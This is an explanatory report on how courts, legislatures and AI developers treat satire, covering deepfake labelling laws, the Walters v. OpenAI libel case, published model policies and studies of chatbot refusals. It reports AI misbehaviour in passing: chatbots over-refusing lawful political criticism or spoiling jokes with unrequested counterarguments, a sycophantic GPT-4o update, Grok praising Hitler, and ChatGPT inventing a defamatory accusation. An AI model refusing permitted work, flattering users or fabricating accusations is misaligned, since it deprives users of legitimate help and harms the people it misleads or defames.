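| Harassment | An address to the target, private details | Earlier messages, blocks or requests to stop, the target's distress |
| Contempt for a group | Dehumanising comparisons, calls for exclusion, who looks ridiculous | The audience, the speaker's record, the likely effect on others |
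| Glorifying violence | Praise for killers or their crimes | Recent attacks, the place of display, who is made to carry the message |

Companies already hold some of the missing facts. A social media platform has the dates of earlier messages and a record of who has blocked whom, and could give these to a classifier along with the post. A chatbot has the conversation, in which a user may mention that the target has asked him to stop, or that he plans to put the poem through her letterbox. If he doesn't mention anything like this, the chatbot can ask what the poem is for, but it has to rely on his answer.

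## Deciding what a label can settle

A label seems like an easy way to supply some of the context a text lacks. If a mock news report is labeled "satire", a judge or a model may not seem to need to work out how readers will take it. Legislators in several American states and the European Union have applied versions of this idea to AI-made media, using two kinds of wording. "This is satire" describes how the author meant the piece, while "Made with AI" describes only how someone produced the sound or picture, which could be part of a joke or a fraud.

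### The Harris video and California's label

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On 26 July 2024 he posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", which put an AI imitation of Harris's voice over her own presidential campaign ad. The voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video on X, which he owns, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". In September Newsom signed two laws on deceptive election media, and Kohls sued the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

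One of the laws, AB 2839, covered digitally altered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It banned such media in the 120 days before an election if they showed a candidate saying or doing something invented and were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satirists could avoid the ban by adding a notice that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any others in the picture, and Kohls said that a notice that size would fill his entire frame.

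Eugene Volokh explained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kamala Harris, Satire, and Where the Wild Things Are* that the label rule covered less than it seemed to. A video that a reasonable person would recognise as satire does not appear authentic, so it was never "materially deceptive" and needed no label. He thought the Harris video was obvious satire from its first sentence, in which she says she is the candidate "because Joe Biden finally exposed his senility at the debate". But the governor thought the same video was illegal, and Volokh admitted that nobody could be sure which of them a judge would agree with. A satirist therefore had to predict how a reasonable viewer would take a video before knowing whether it needed a label, even though a label is supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

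California had the same difficulty. In 2024 the state's lawyers said that a voter could have concluded the Harris video was real. In 2025 they argued that the law did not reach the plaintiffs' humorous videos, because parody does not claim to be authentic. When the judge asked about the Harris video itself, the state's lawyer took no position. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California treated this as evidence that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

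### Why the court objected

Under the First Amendment, a government that restricts speech because of its content must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason, but he blocked most of the law in October 2024. In August 2025, he permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls and the two other plaintiffs, including the Babylon Bee, a conservative Christian satire website.

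His objections to the label changed between the two rulings. In 2024 he mainly objected to its size, because a notice that fills the screen "drowns out" the message. He wrote that labelling rules might survive if California made them narrow enough, and he left one in force. That rule, which he called reasonable on its face, required a spoken notice at the start and end of an audio recording and every two minutes in between.

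By 2025 Mendez was less accommodating. The state suggested keeping the label but dropping the letter-size rule. He replied that the remaining rule would single out satire, while people who made serious fakes to deceive voters would not have to label them. He also rejected the spoken notice, which applied to candidates who faked recordings of themselves. He wrote of satire labels in general that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke."

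That sentence became the best-known line of the case, but Mendez cited no evidence about audiences to support it. Kohls's own video counts against it as a general claim, because he had put "PARODY" in the title and evidently did not think it ruined the joke. A word in a title is much less intrusive than a notice across the whole picture, and a satirist who chooses a label can fit it to the joke. The ruling is more persuasive against compelled labels and their required size than against labels in general.

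Mendez preferred remedies that leave the original alone, such as fact-checking and X's Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and attach to posts. These are also labels, but they come from other people and usually arrive late. California's expert said that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract, and a note doesn't help someone who voted before it appeared.

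The companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The law therefore failed for a reason unrelated to satire. California has appealed, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

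### Hawaii, New Mexico and Montana

Hawaii's law made no exception for satire. In election years, it was a crime to recklessly distribute a digitally made "advertisement" that would lead a reasonable viewer to believe a false depiction, if the distributor disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. A disclaimer removed liability, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest text. Anyone who altered an existing picture also had to cite the original.

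The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers, challenged the law. O'Brien wanted to post pictures including an AI-generated image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The state argued that no reasonable person could believe content that its creators identified as satire. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge answered that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news and that fact-checking sites had examined them. O'Brien's images also looked "remarkably like" the governor.

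A satirist who challenges a labelling law has to show that it covers the joke, and so argues that a reasonable viewer might be fooled, which is the opposite of what a satirist accused of libel argues. The state, in turn, insists that nobody would be fooled. The Hawaii judge relied on real people's mistakes, which seems to conflict with *New Times v. Isaacks*, where such mistakes did not decide how a reasonable reader would understand the text. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the plaintiffs in the Hawaii case only had to show that the law arguably applied to them. The ruling therefore shouldn't be used as evidence that the Bee's articles would fool a reasonable reader in a libel case.

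On 30 January 2026 the judge permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. She adopted Mendez's remark about killing the joke, and found that the state had not shown why public education, targeted corrections and existing laws would be inadequate. The state's lawyers had conceded that the law could apply to a private message seen by one person. Hawaii did not appeal, and in May it agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025), a page by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs and updated the page after the settlement.

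New Mexico's requirement is milder, which makes the Bee's suit there a better test of labels. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a notice that an image, video or recording "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". On a picture or video, the notice only has to be "easily readable". The statute exempts advertisements that reasonably count as satire only if they carry the notice.

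On 4 August 2026 the Bee posted a mock tourist advertisement for the state. It included an AI-generated video in which David Thomson, a state supreme court judge on the ballot that November, announces a ruling against the Second Amendment, the First Amendment "or any other amendment that lets people do things". The site sued a week later. The Babylon Bee's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the law applies all year and allows fines of up to $1,000 for each violation, with a maximum of $20,000. This is the plaintiff's account. The Bee's lawyers listed the case as active in August.

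A viewer who believed that Thomson had made this announcement would learn from the notice that the footage was fake, but most viewers would already know because judges do not talk like that. A small notice would therefore probably add little clarity to this video and do it little damage. It would be more useful on a video in which the same judge calmly announced a plausible ruling. New Mexico may lose even if its notice would do no damage, because the constitutional objection to forcing people to say things they would rather not say applies to a notice of any size.

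Montana requires a disclaimer on advertisements in the 60 days before an election if they contain AI content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against Dan Bartel, a former state lawmaker, and his political committee. *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that the dispute was over a political mailer. Watters found only that the law probably violates the First Amendment, and her order protects only the people who sued, as Mendez's does in California.

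These are trial judges' decisions, and other judges may disagree. They also concern what governments may compel, not what a company may add to its own model's output. A company can still take from the rulings that a label should not obstruct the work, and that singling out satire for labels makes little sense when deliberate fakes carry none.

### The European Union's lighter duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats satire as a special case, but it requires less of satirists than California did. Under Article 50(4), people who use an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", they need only disclose that the work contains such content, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A line in the closing credits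 of a comedy programme might be enough. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

The Act does not say to whom the satire must be evident. It defines a deepfake partly as content that would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful, so the lighter duty applies to content that could fool somebody but is also evidently satirical. The most likely way to reconcile these requirements is to assess the clip separately from the whole work. A faked speech by Mayor Holt may look real even though the programme around it, with its laughing audience, is obviously a comedy.

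That reading works as long as the clip stays in the programme. If a viewer posts a twenty-second excerpt, the audience, the weatherman and the closing credits are lost. A sensible test would be what is evident to an ordinary member of the audience the maker can expect, including people likely to see a clip on social media. This is close to the courts' reasonable reader, with the same uncertainty about how much that reader knows. The European Commission began organising a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that is meant to help with marking and labelling AI content, but agreement on an icon would not settle whether a particular sketch is evidently satirical.

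The duty to label deepfakes covers images, audio and video, so it does not apply to a chatbot's mock press release. Article 50(4) has a separate rule for AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. Both duties fall on "deployers", and the Act's definition of that term excludes a private person who posts a joke for fun. Much of the satire people request from chatbots will therefore need no label under Article 50(4).

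### Warning of error and declaring fiction

Chatbots already carry a different kind of notice, a warning that their answers may be wrong. Such warnings helped defeat the radio host Mark Walters's libel claim over ChatGPT in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. According to the media-law blog Inforrm, the journalist Frederick Riehl was using ChatGPT to research a real lawsuit about firearms. After Riehl had tried several times to get a summary and failed, the chatbot invented one in which Walters was accused of embezzlement.

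The court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as stating actual facts. He knew the chatbot's limitations and had seen repeated warnings.
- Walters had not shown negligence, or the actual malice that a public figure must prove.
- He could not show any damages that the law would compensate, since the only person who read the accusation had concluded that it was false.

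Volokh argued in Reason that a warning of possible error should not protect an AI company. No newspaper could accuse John Smith of child abuse and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Users might agree to accept the risk of errors, but they cannot give up the rights of somebody the chatbot defames. He thought a notice that a text is fiction or parody may well work, however. A writer who labels a text as parody is telling readers not to take it as an accusation, whereas a warning of possible error only makes the accusation less confident.

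The Georgia decision does not refute him, because it rested only partly on the warnings. Riehl was also an experienced user who had been having trouble with the chatbot that day and found out that the story was false. Someone who received the same paragraph by email would have had none of this information. Inforrm also points out that as people come to rely on chatbots at work, it may become harder to argue that no reasonable user would believe one. A developer should therefore not count on a warning under the chat box to protect the target of a mock news story, because users can copy the story without the warning.

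Even labeling a text as fiction does not always protect its author, as Volokh's example of the disguised novel showed. A label is evidence of how people will read the text, but the text itself is sometimes stronger evidence.

### What readers gain and what the joke loses

Experiments give some support to labels that identify humour. In 2019 the communication researchers R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen published *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, which reports two online studies of notices attached to inaccurate political posts. The first, with 218 participants, compared a warning from fact-checkers, a warning from other users, and a notice that the publisher described itself as a source of humour. The humour notice reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, especially among people already inclined to believe them. The researchers found no evidence that the other two warnings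 helped. The second study, with 610 participants, produced the same pattern.

The participants also resented the humour notice less. This makes sense, because people may suspect a fact-checker of bias, but it is harder to argue with a publisher who admits to joking. The result favours wording such as "from a satirical website" over "disputed" or "manipulated by AI". It does not show how well labels work on a realistic video, and because it concerns belief and sharing, it does not show how much a label reduces enjoyment.

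That loss must depend on how the joke works. *The Onion*'s argument against labels applies mainly to deadpan pieces. A notice above the headline spoils the trick, but one at the end preserves it for anyone who reads that far. A label at the top would slightly weaken the wetland story about Mayor Holt. It would barely affect a sketch in which she flies to the moon in a cement mixer, but few people need a label to recognize that as satire. Labels are most useful on plausible satire, but they also harm the joke most there.

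Satirists sometimes avoid this problem by making the label funny. The Babylon Bee's slogan, "Fake news you can trust", tells visitors what kind of site they are on without interrupting any article. A chatbot could similarly head the mayor's story "The Station Road Bugle, wrong about everything since 1911". A user can delete that heading as easily as a plain notice, but has less reason to, because it is part of the joke. An absurd detail in the middle of the story is even harder to remove, because the user would have to rewrite the story. If the model adds a note outside the text, such as "Here is your satirical article", a user who copies the story will usually leave the note behind in the conversation.

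Labels come off so easily that a policy cannot assume later readers will see one. Nor should a policy treat a user's label as permission, because people who wanted to spread lies would soon learn to call them satire. Even an accurate label can fail to help the target. The word "satire" above the sketch about Mayor Holt and the paving company would not remove the implied bribe. "Made with AI" would help even less, because a generated picture can also accompany a true accusation.

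A label does little to reduce harm that doesn't come from a mistaken belief. Jurors compensated Jerry Falwell for his distress over the *Hustler* parody even though it carried a disclaimer in small print. If the neighbour who texts limericks to Mayor Holt at three in the morning labelled each one "parody", the mayor would be just as frightened.

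## What published model policies say about satire

What a chatbot will write depends on its developer's rules, and several developers have published theirs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one of the longest, and the clauses quoted below come from the version of 27 October 2025. Its firmest boundaries have "root" authority. Among the defaults, only an explicit request can override a "user" rule, but context alone can override a "guideline", so a request for a realistic pirate also allows swearing.

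### Invented facts

In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user writing a satirical news article about the economy asks the model to make up official statistics. The model should comply, and in the sample answer the Ministry of Finance announces 2.3% unemployment and a 50% fall in inflation. OpenAI explains, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

This resembles the courts' reasonable-reader test, except that the only reader who counts is the user. Anyone else who receives the finished article may well believe its unemployment rate of 2.3%. The example is fairly harmless because it names nobody, but the same reasoning would let a user request a believable false story about Mayor Holt taking a bribe. The rule against lying also prohibits misleading "third parties", but OpenAI doesn't apply that part to the article.

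OpenAI leaves much of this problem to its usage policies, which govern what people do with the text. In another example, a developer tells the model to hide which system it runs on. OpenAI wants the model to obey without enforcing truthfulness, but warns that misleading others with its output may break the usage policies. If someone passes off a mock news story as real, the company can act against the account, but by then people have read the story.

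### Insults to individuals

The rule against abuse has user-level authority. The model should avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly asks for it and the request breaks no other principle. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, and in the approved answer the model tells him he is shorter than the growth rate of the inverse Ackermann function, which grows extremely slowly. Refusing him would be a violation, which is consistent with what OpenAI wrote about roasts in March 2026.

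In a companion example, a user complains that a coworker types slowly. The model should sympathise, and a sarcastic remark about the coworker counts as a violation because the user didn't ask for one. If he had, the rule's wording would apparently permit it. The exception for explicit requests doesn't distinguish between users who want to be mocked and users who want someone else mocked, or between mocking a head of state and mocking a classmate. The European Court of Human Rights would start with those differences.

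OpenAI has since added some protection for the classmate. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. These principles depend on the user's age, so they don't cover an adult who asks for jokes about a thirteen-year-old.

The abuse rule mentions harassment but doesn't define it or refer to repetition, so it wouldn't stop Mayor Holt's neighbour from requesting his nightly limericks in separate conversations.

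### Insults to groups

OpenAI's model must not produce hateful material that targets "protected groups", such as those defined by race, religion or disability, and no user can override this rule. The ban includes slurs, insults and anything that "demeans or dehumanizes". It goes further than the hate-speech ban that survived in *Whatcott*, which doesn't cover mere ridicule, so the model has to refuse some jokes that a Canadian could lawfully print. A private company may make that choice, but "demeans" is as broad as "denigrates" in the Council of Europe's definition of hate speech.

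Most of OpenAI's examples are easy to judge. One user wants more ways to taunt a gay pupil, and another wants reasons for putting Christians in camps. The example in which a professor asks for a roast of himself would be harder if he were deaf and wanted jokes about his hearing aid. Its heading, "Roasting based on non-protected characteristics", suggests that the model should refuse to joke about his deafness. But a deaf man joking about himself is hardly attacking deaf people, and the rule doesn't mention consent.

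Religious satire raises a similar difficulty because the rule protects people from attacks on account of their religion but doesn't mention doctrines or institutions. In one example, the model may call "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people outdated and harmful, with the note that this doesn't condemn any religion. By analogy, a sketch about a church's finances should be acceptable, but not one about how stupid its members are. The rule doesn't make clear whether a cartoon of a prophet, which falls somewhere between the two, would be acceptable.

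### Speaking as a bigot

Councillor Grubb's pest-control notice is a harder case, because it mocks him by repeating in full his insult to an ethnic minority. Whether OpenAI's model should write it depends on the hate rule's one exception, which allows the model to include "references or depictions of hateful content from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts, provided it doesn't endorse or legitimize the hatred.

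The notice seems to qualify because it is critical and endorses nothing, but it isn't objective, since Grubb expresses only his own opinions. In the closest example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, along with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer identifies the slogan as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. An answer that only says the slogan was common at the time is a violation. Satire that had to include such explicit commentary would no longer be satire. A disclaimer might not help either, since OpenAI rejects a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS "even with a disclaimer".

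Two other passages support opposite readings. The rule on erotica and gore makes an exception for "artistic" contexts, but the exception for hateful content doesn't include that word. A lawyer might conclude that OpenAI left it out on purpose. Under the other passage, the model should help with role play and creative work "without attempting to impose an objective point of view". That passage has only user-level authority, so it can't override the hate rule, though it may show what OpenAI wants in general.

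These OpenAI clauses don't settle the case. The more generous reading is better, because the strict one would permit an essay about prejudice but forbid Defoe's *Shortest Way with the Dissenters*. A model trained on the current wording could reasonably follow either reading, so a satirist who asks for Grubb's notice twice might get it once and be refused the other time.

OpenAI's policy allows more help for a satirist who has already written the notice. The model may translate, summarise, classify or correct sensitive text that the user supplies, as long as it adds no new disallowed material. So it could fix Grubb's grammar but not give him another joke in the same vein. The exception also covers content moderation, where the model has to read hateful posts to judge them.

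### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a response to models having to use judgment in situations their instructions "don't explicitly address". Grubb's notice fits that description fairly well. The new version groups the guidance under five values, including minimizing harm and faithfulness to what people intend.

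The change matters less for satire than this suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples on hate have the same fault.

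Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what a user wants. This could help with requests for satire. Memory might show that a user writes for a comedy revue, or that he has asked for thirty limericks about the same neighbor, which could suggest harassment.

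### Meta's rule and the two buttons

Meta, which owns Facebook, has a rule that fits Grubb much better, although it governs what users post rather than what a chatbot writes. Meta adopted it publicly after a dispute over a meme. In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon of a sweating man who can't decide which of two buttons to press. A Turkish flag covered his face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other claimed that the Armenians were terrorists who had deserved it.

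Facebook removed the meme, eventually citing its ban on hate speech. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In May 2021 the Board ordered Facebook to restore the meme. The majority thought it mocked the Turkish government for both denying a massacre and excusing it. A minority thought it wasn't clear enough that the user meant to criticise the government.

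Facebook already had an exception for satire, but only in its internal guidance, so the user could not have known about it. The Board told the company to publish the exception and to give moderators enough time and local knowledge to recognise satire. Meta's public rules now allow otherwise forbidden content if the post satirises the offending part, or attributes it to someone else in order to mock or criticise them.

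That wording shifts the question from the text's point of view to the joke's target. Grubb's notice passes because the post attributes the contempt to Grubb and ridicules him for it. The original notice, which stops after the insult, fails. The test still requires judgment, as the Board's own disagreement shows. The meme's familiar format helped, because readers know that the sweating man is the fool. A model would also need to know the format, and something about Turkey's official position, to tell who was being mocked.

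### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic relies less on rules. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as those on mass-casualty weapons and sexual material involving children, but the list doesn't include insults or hate speech. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. For most requests, Claude has to weigh possible harm against other values, including creative expression, and Anthropic describes refusing to engage with fiction as a familiar kind of excessive caution. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so a mock press release requested by a user isn't a lie.

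The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. This is useful for satire because most people who ask for a sketch about a mayor and her potholes presumably want to laugh at the mayor, while those who ask for ten jokes about a named classmate's hearing aid probably include a good number of bullies. The results may be as hard to predict as those of the Strasbourg court's weighing. A separate usage policy bars Anthropic's customers from using Claude to harass people or promote hatred.

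The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users to generate hate speech, harassment, bullying and insults. Read literally, the ban on insults covers nearly every roast. Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. Unlike OpenAI's exception for hateful content, this one mentions art, which would help Grubb. But Google decides when to make an exception, and satirists can't tell in advance whether they will get one. The policy also bans impersonating a person without disclosure in order to deceive. That clause doesn't cover an obvious parody, because its author doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

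xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, set out mostly general duties in its January 2025 acceptable use policy, such as obeying the law and not harming people. Its instructions to Grok were more specific. In July 2025 they told the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the line after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. The instruction was hardly the only possible cause, but it illustrates a drafting problem. Permission to be offensive doesn't tell a model who the joke should be on, and a satirist and a bigot can both use it.

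### Local law and what the model leaves out

OpenAI tells its models to follow applicable law, including local law where it deploys a model locally. If the law requires a model to leave out material that OpenAI's own rules allow, the model must tell the user in each affected answer what type of material is missing and why, without revealing it.

Suppose a chatbot deployed in Germany writes a poem about President Erdoğan and leaves out sexual lines like those the Hamburg courts banned. Under this rule, it should tell the user that it has omitted sexual insults about a named politician because of German law. The user can then disagree or consult a lawyer. However, the rule has a large gap because it doesn't apply when the model omits something under OpenAI's own rules, and a user may find it hard to tell those omissions from the legal ones.

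Models may also have absorbed a country's restrictions without anyone instructing them to. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* asks AI companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer. Disclosure is much harder when a model has picked up a reluctance in training that nobody has noticed than when its developer has given it a rule.

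### How chatbots respond in practice

Models don't always follow their developers' policies. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well they do, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's specification prohibits that. Tests of what models actually refuse are therefore more useful to a satirist than the policy text.

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published its first evaluation of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* It examines how far answers from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI models reflect national laws against criticising leaders and governments. The testers asked the models for politically critical flyers and poems about different places. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about places that restrict it.

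The models are more than twice as likely to refuse a satirist when the target is a government that punishes satire. This is backwards from the satirist's point of view, since those governments have the fewest critics at home who can write satire themselves. It also reverses the reasoning in the European cases, where judges expect politicians to tolerate more mockery than other people. The Oversight Board worries that products built on these models could spread the restrictions to users in other countries.

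The test doesn't establish why the gap exists. Developers may have trained models to be careful about certain governments, or the models may have learned from text in which censorship had already reduced criticism of those governments. The Board leaves open whether the pattern is intentional. The result is good evidence about how models handle political criticism, but only suggestive evidence about satire, because a critical poem isn't necessarily satirical.

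The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested how chatbots handled controversial opinions in February 2024. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt write that the prompts asked for the main arguments behind contentious statements, such as the claim that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States, and for Facebook posts supporting and opposing them. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to the report's text in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy). They were also generally willing to argue one side of a question but not the other. The same imbalance in satire would limit comedians who wanted help mocking the party a chatbot refused to mock.

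The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, returned to the subject in October 2025 with *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test*, which announced a study of how eight popular chatbots handle lawful but controversial speech. Outright refusals had become rare by then, but the think tank found modest evidence of "soft moderation", in which a model answers but adds arguments against what the user asked for. It attributes the remaining differences between models mainly to companies' design choices, because the training data probably varies little.

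That improvement is real, but soft moderation harms satire more than it harms argument. An essay still works with a paragraph of objections at the end. If Councillor Grubb's notice closes with a reminder that diversity enriches our communities, the model has complied with the request but spoiled the joke, and a test that counts only refusals would record this as a success.

The policies overlap only partly with the questions courts ask about a joke. Most deal with contempt for groups, but they contain little about repetition beyond the word "harassment". The table covers OpenAI's October 2025 rules on lying, abuse and hateful content, and only the satire allowance from Meta's policies.

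| Policy | Fact | Target | Public interest | Repetition | Group contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether the user expects the truth | Whether it is an individual or a protected group | No test | Harassment, undefined | Forbidden, with an exception for critical, analytical or educational contexts |
| Anthropic | Whether the assertion is sincere | Part of weighing the harm | Creative expression has weight | Harassment, in the usage policy | Promoting hatred, in the usage policy |
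| Google | Whether there is intent to deceive | Covers insults to anyone | Exceptions for art and substantial public benefit | Harassment and bullying | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |
| Meta | No test | Whom or what the post mocks | No test | No test | Acceptable if the post mocks the contempt |

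## Turning a legal test into yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's rule against "gratuitous abuse" leaves the model to decide what counts as gratuitous. Researchers in Germany have tried to be more exact about insult and defamation by splitting the law into short yes-or-no questions that a language model or a person without legal training can answer in order.

Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch drew up the scheme in *From Legal to Technical Concept* (2019), after a German statute gave social networks 24 hours to delete an obviously unlawful post once it was reported. The questions come from the criminal code and the Constitutional Court's guidelines rather than past verdicts, so the scheme can in principle handle a kind of post that no court has seen. It uses only the text of the post because that is what a platform's moderators have in front of them.

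### Six questions about a traffic cone

Suppose a resident of Mayor Holt's town posts, "Mayor Holt has the brains of a traffic cone and is less use on Station Road." The six questions apply to it as follows.

1. Does the post target somebody with a right to honour? A living person counts, and so does a group specific enough for every member to feel insulted, such as the language teachers at one school. Governments and newspapers count too, but "men" is too broad. Mayor Holt is a living person, so the answer is yes.
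2. Is the statement disparaging? It is enough to allege a shortcoming that could lower the target's standing. Yes.
3. Is it a value judgment, as opposed to a factual claim? No court could take evidence on whether the mayor resembles a traffic cone, so yes.
4. Is it an abusive insult, meaning a taboo expression that serves only to degrade? The researchers knew of one example that the Constitutional Court had accepted, "cripple" for a disabled person. "Traffic cone" is nowhere near that, so no.
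5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest? The state of Station Road is a public issue. Yes.
6. Is it abusive criticism, which goes beyond plausible criticism mainly to offend? The post is rude, but it is a complaint about the roads. No.

The verdict is "usually not punishable". The process could have ended earlier, because a post that targets nobody in particular is immediately classed as lawful and an abusive insult as punishable. The last two questions have four possible combinations of answers, but the scheme gives a verdict for only two.

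| Public interest? | Abusive criticism? | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The traffic cone post | Usually not punishable |
| No | Yes | Twenty verses about the mayor's face after a parking dispute | Usually punishable |
| Yes | Yes | Obscene verses about her that also attack her record on roads | None |
| No | No | A remark that a neighbour sings like a blocked drain | None |

### What the questions leave out

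Where the table gives no verdict, a German judge would weigh all the circumstances, a step Zufall and colleagues marked "not implemented". This is a serious gap for satire, because the hardest cases tend to be both political and abusive. Jan Böhmermann's poem about President Erdoğan would probably require that step.

The scheme also stops at a factual claim, because deciding whether it is true takes evidence from outside the post. If the resident had written that Mayor Holt took £40,000 from a paving company, the only result would be that a court needs to examine the claim.

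The six questions also don't cover satirical form. German courts strip away a satirist's exaggeration before they judge the message, but the scheme doesn't include this step. The researchers did it themselves without saying so. One of their examples of a contribution to public debate is the statement that Angela Merkel, then chancellor, "prostitutes herself for the German car industry". Taken literally, that is a factual claim, and the scheme should have stopped there. They evidently read it as a metaphor, as most German voters would. A model that follows the questions exactly might not, so a policy writer who borrows the scheme should add an opening question about what the message is in plain words.

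### How consistently people answer

Two qualified lawyers answered the questions for the same 200 tweets. They agreed 98.5% of the time on whether a tweet targeted a living individual, but only 87% on abusive criticism. They gave identical answers to every question for 82% of the tweets.

Student assistants without legal training did much worse. The majority answers of three students matched a lawyer's on every question for 38% of tweets, and the figure for paid crowd workers was 17.5%. These figures somewhat understate agreement, because one mistake at the start can cause up to five more. But the students also had trouble with individual questions, and matched the lawyer on abusive criticism for only 53% of tweets. Splitting a legal test into steps shows where people disagree, but it doesn't make vague concepts precise.

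The scheme's best result is how many offensive tweets it lets through. Earlier annotators had marked 844 of the tweets as offensive, and a policy banning offensive posts would have removed them all. When a lawyer applied the questions to these tweets, about nine in ten came out as not punishable or usually not punishable under the insult and defamation laws. Half were ruled out at the first question because they attacked no specific person or group.

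### Language models and the six questions

GermEval is a series of competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same German texts. One of the 2026 tasks was to find tweets that fall under the insult and defamation laws. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, had 3,263 labelled tweets to work with, about 13% of them marked as criminally relevant. ("Unlawful" is used below for short, though only a court could decide that.)

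They tested four open models, which anyone can download and run, and gave them four levels of legal detail in the prompt:

- the numbers and titles of the relevant sections of the criminal code;
- a short description of what makes a post unlawful;
- all six questions in a single prompt;
- each question in a prompt of its own, with ordinary software working out the verdict from the answers.

In most runs, the researchers also gave the models eight labelled tweets as examples, often chosen for their similarity to the tweet being tested. They used cross-validation, splitting the data into four parts and testing the models on each part in turn, with examples taken only from the other three.

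A competition needs a verdict on every tweet, so Gnadt and colleagues treated all undecided cases as "not punishable", because doubt favours the accused. That is reasonable in criminal law but has an odd effect on defamation. If a resident falsely posts that Mayor Holt took a bribe, he has made a factual claim, so the process stops and the post is treated as not punishable, yet the system may flag a post in which he calls his neighbour a blockhead.

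The best result with retrieved examples came from Gemma-4 26B with all six questions in one prompt. Its macro F1 was 0.733, and on unlawful tweets its precision was 0.445 and its recall 0.740. The same set-up did nearly as well on the competition's separate test tweets, scoring 0.72.

A fixed set of eight examples scored slightly higher in cross-validation, at 0.754. The researchers had chosen it as the best of 30 random sets tested on 300 of the labelled tweets, which may have inflated its score. They did not enter it in the competition, so it has no score on new tweets.

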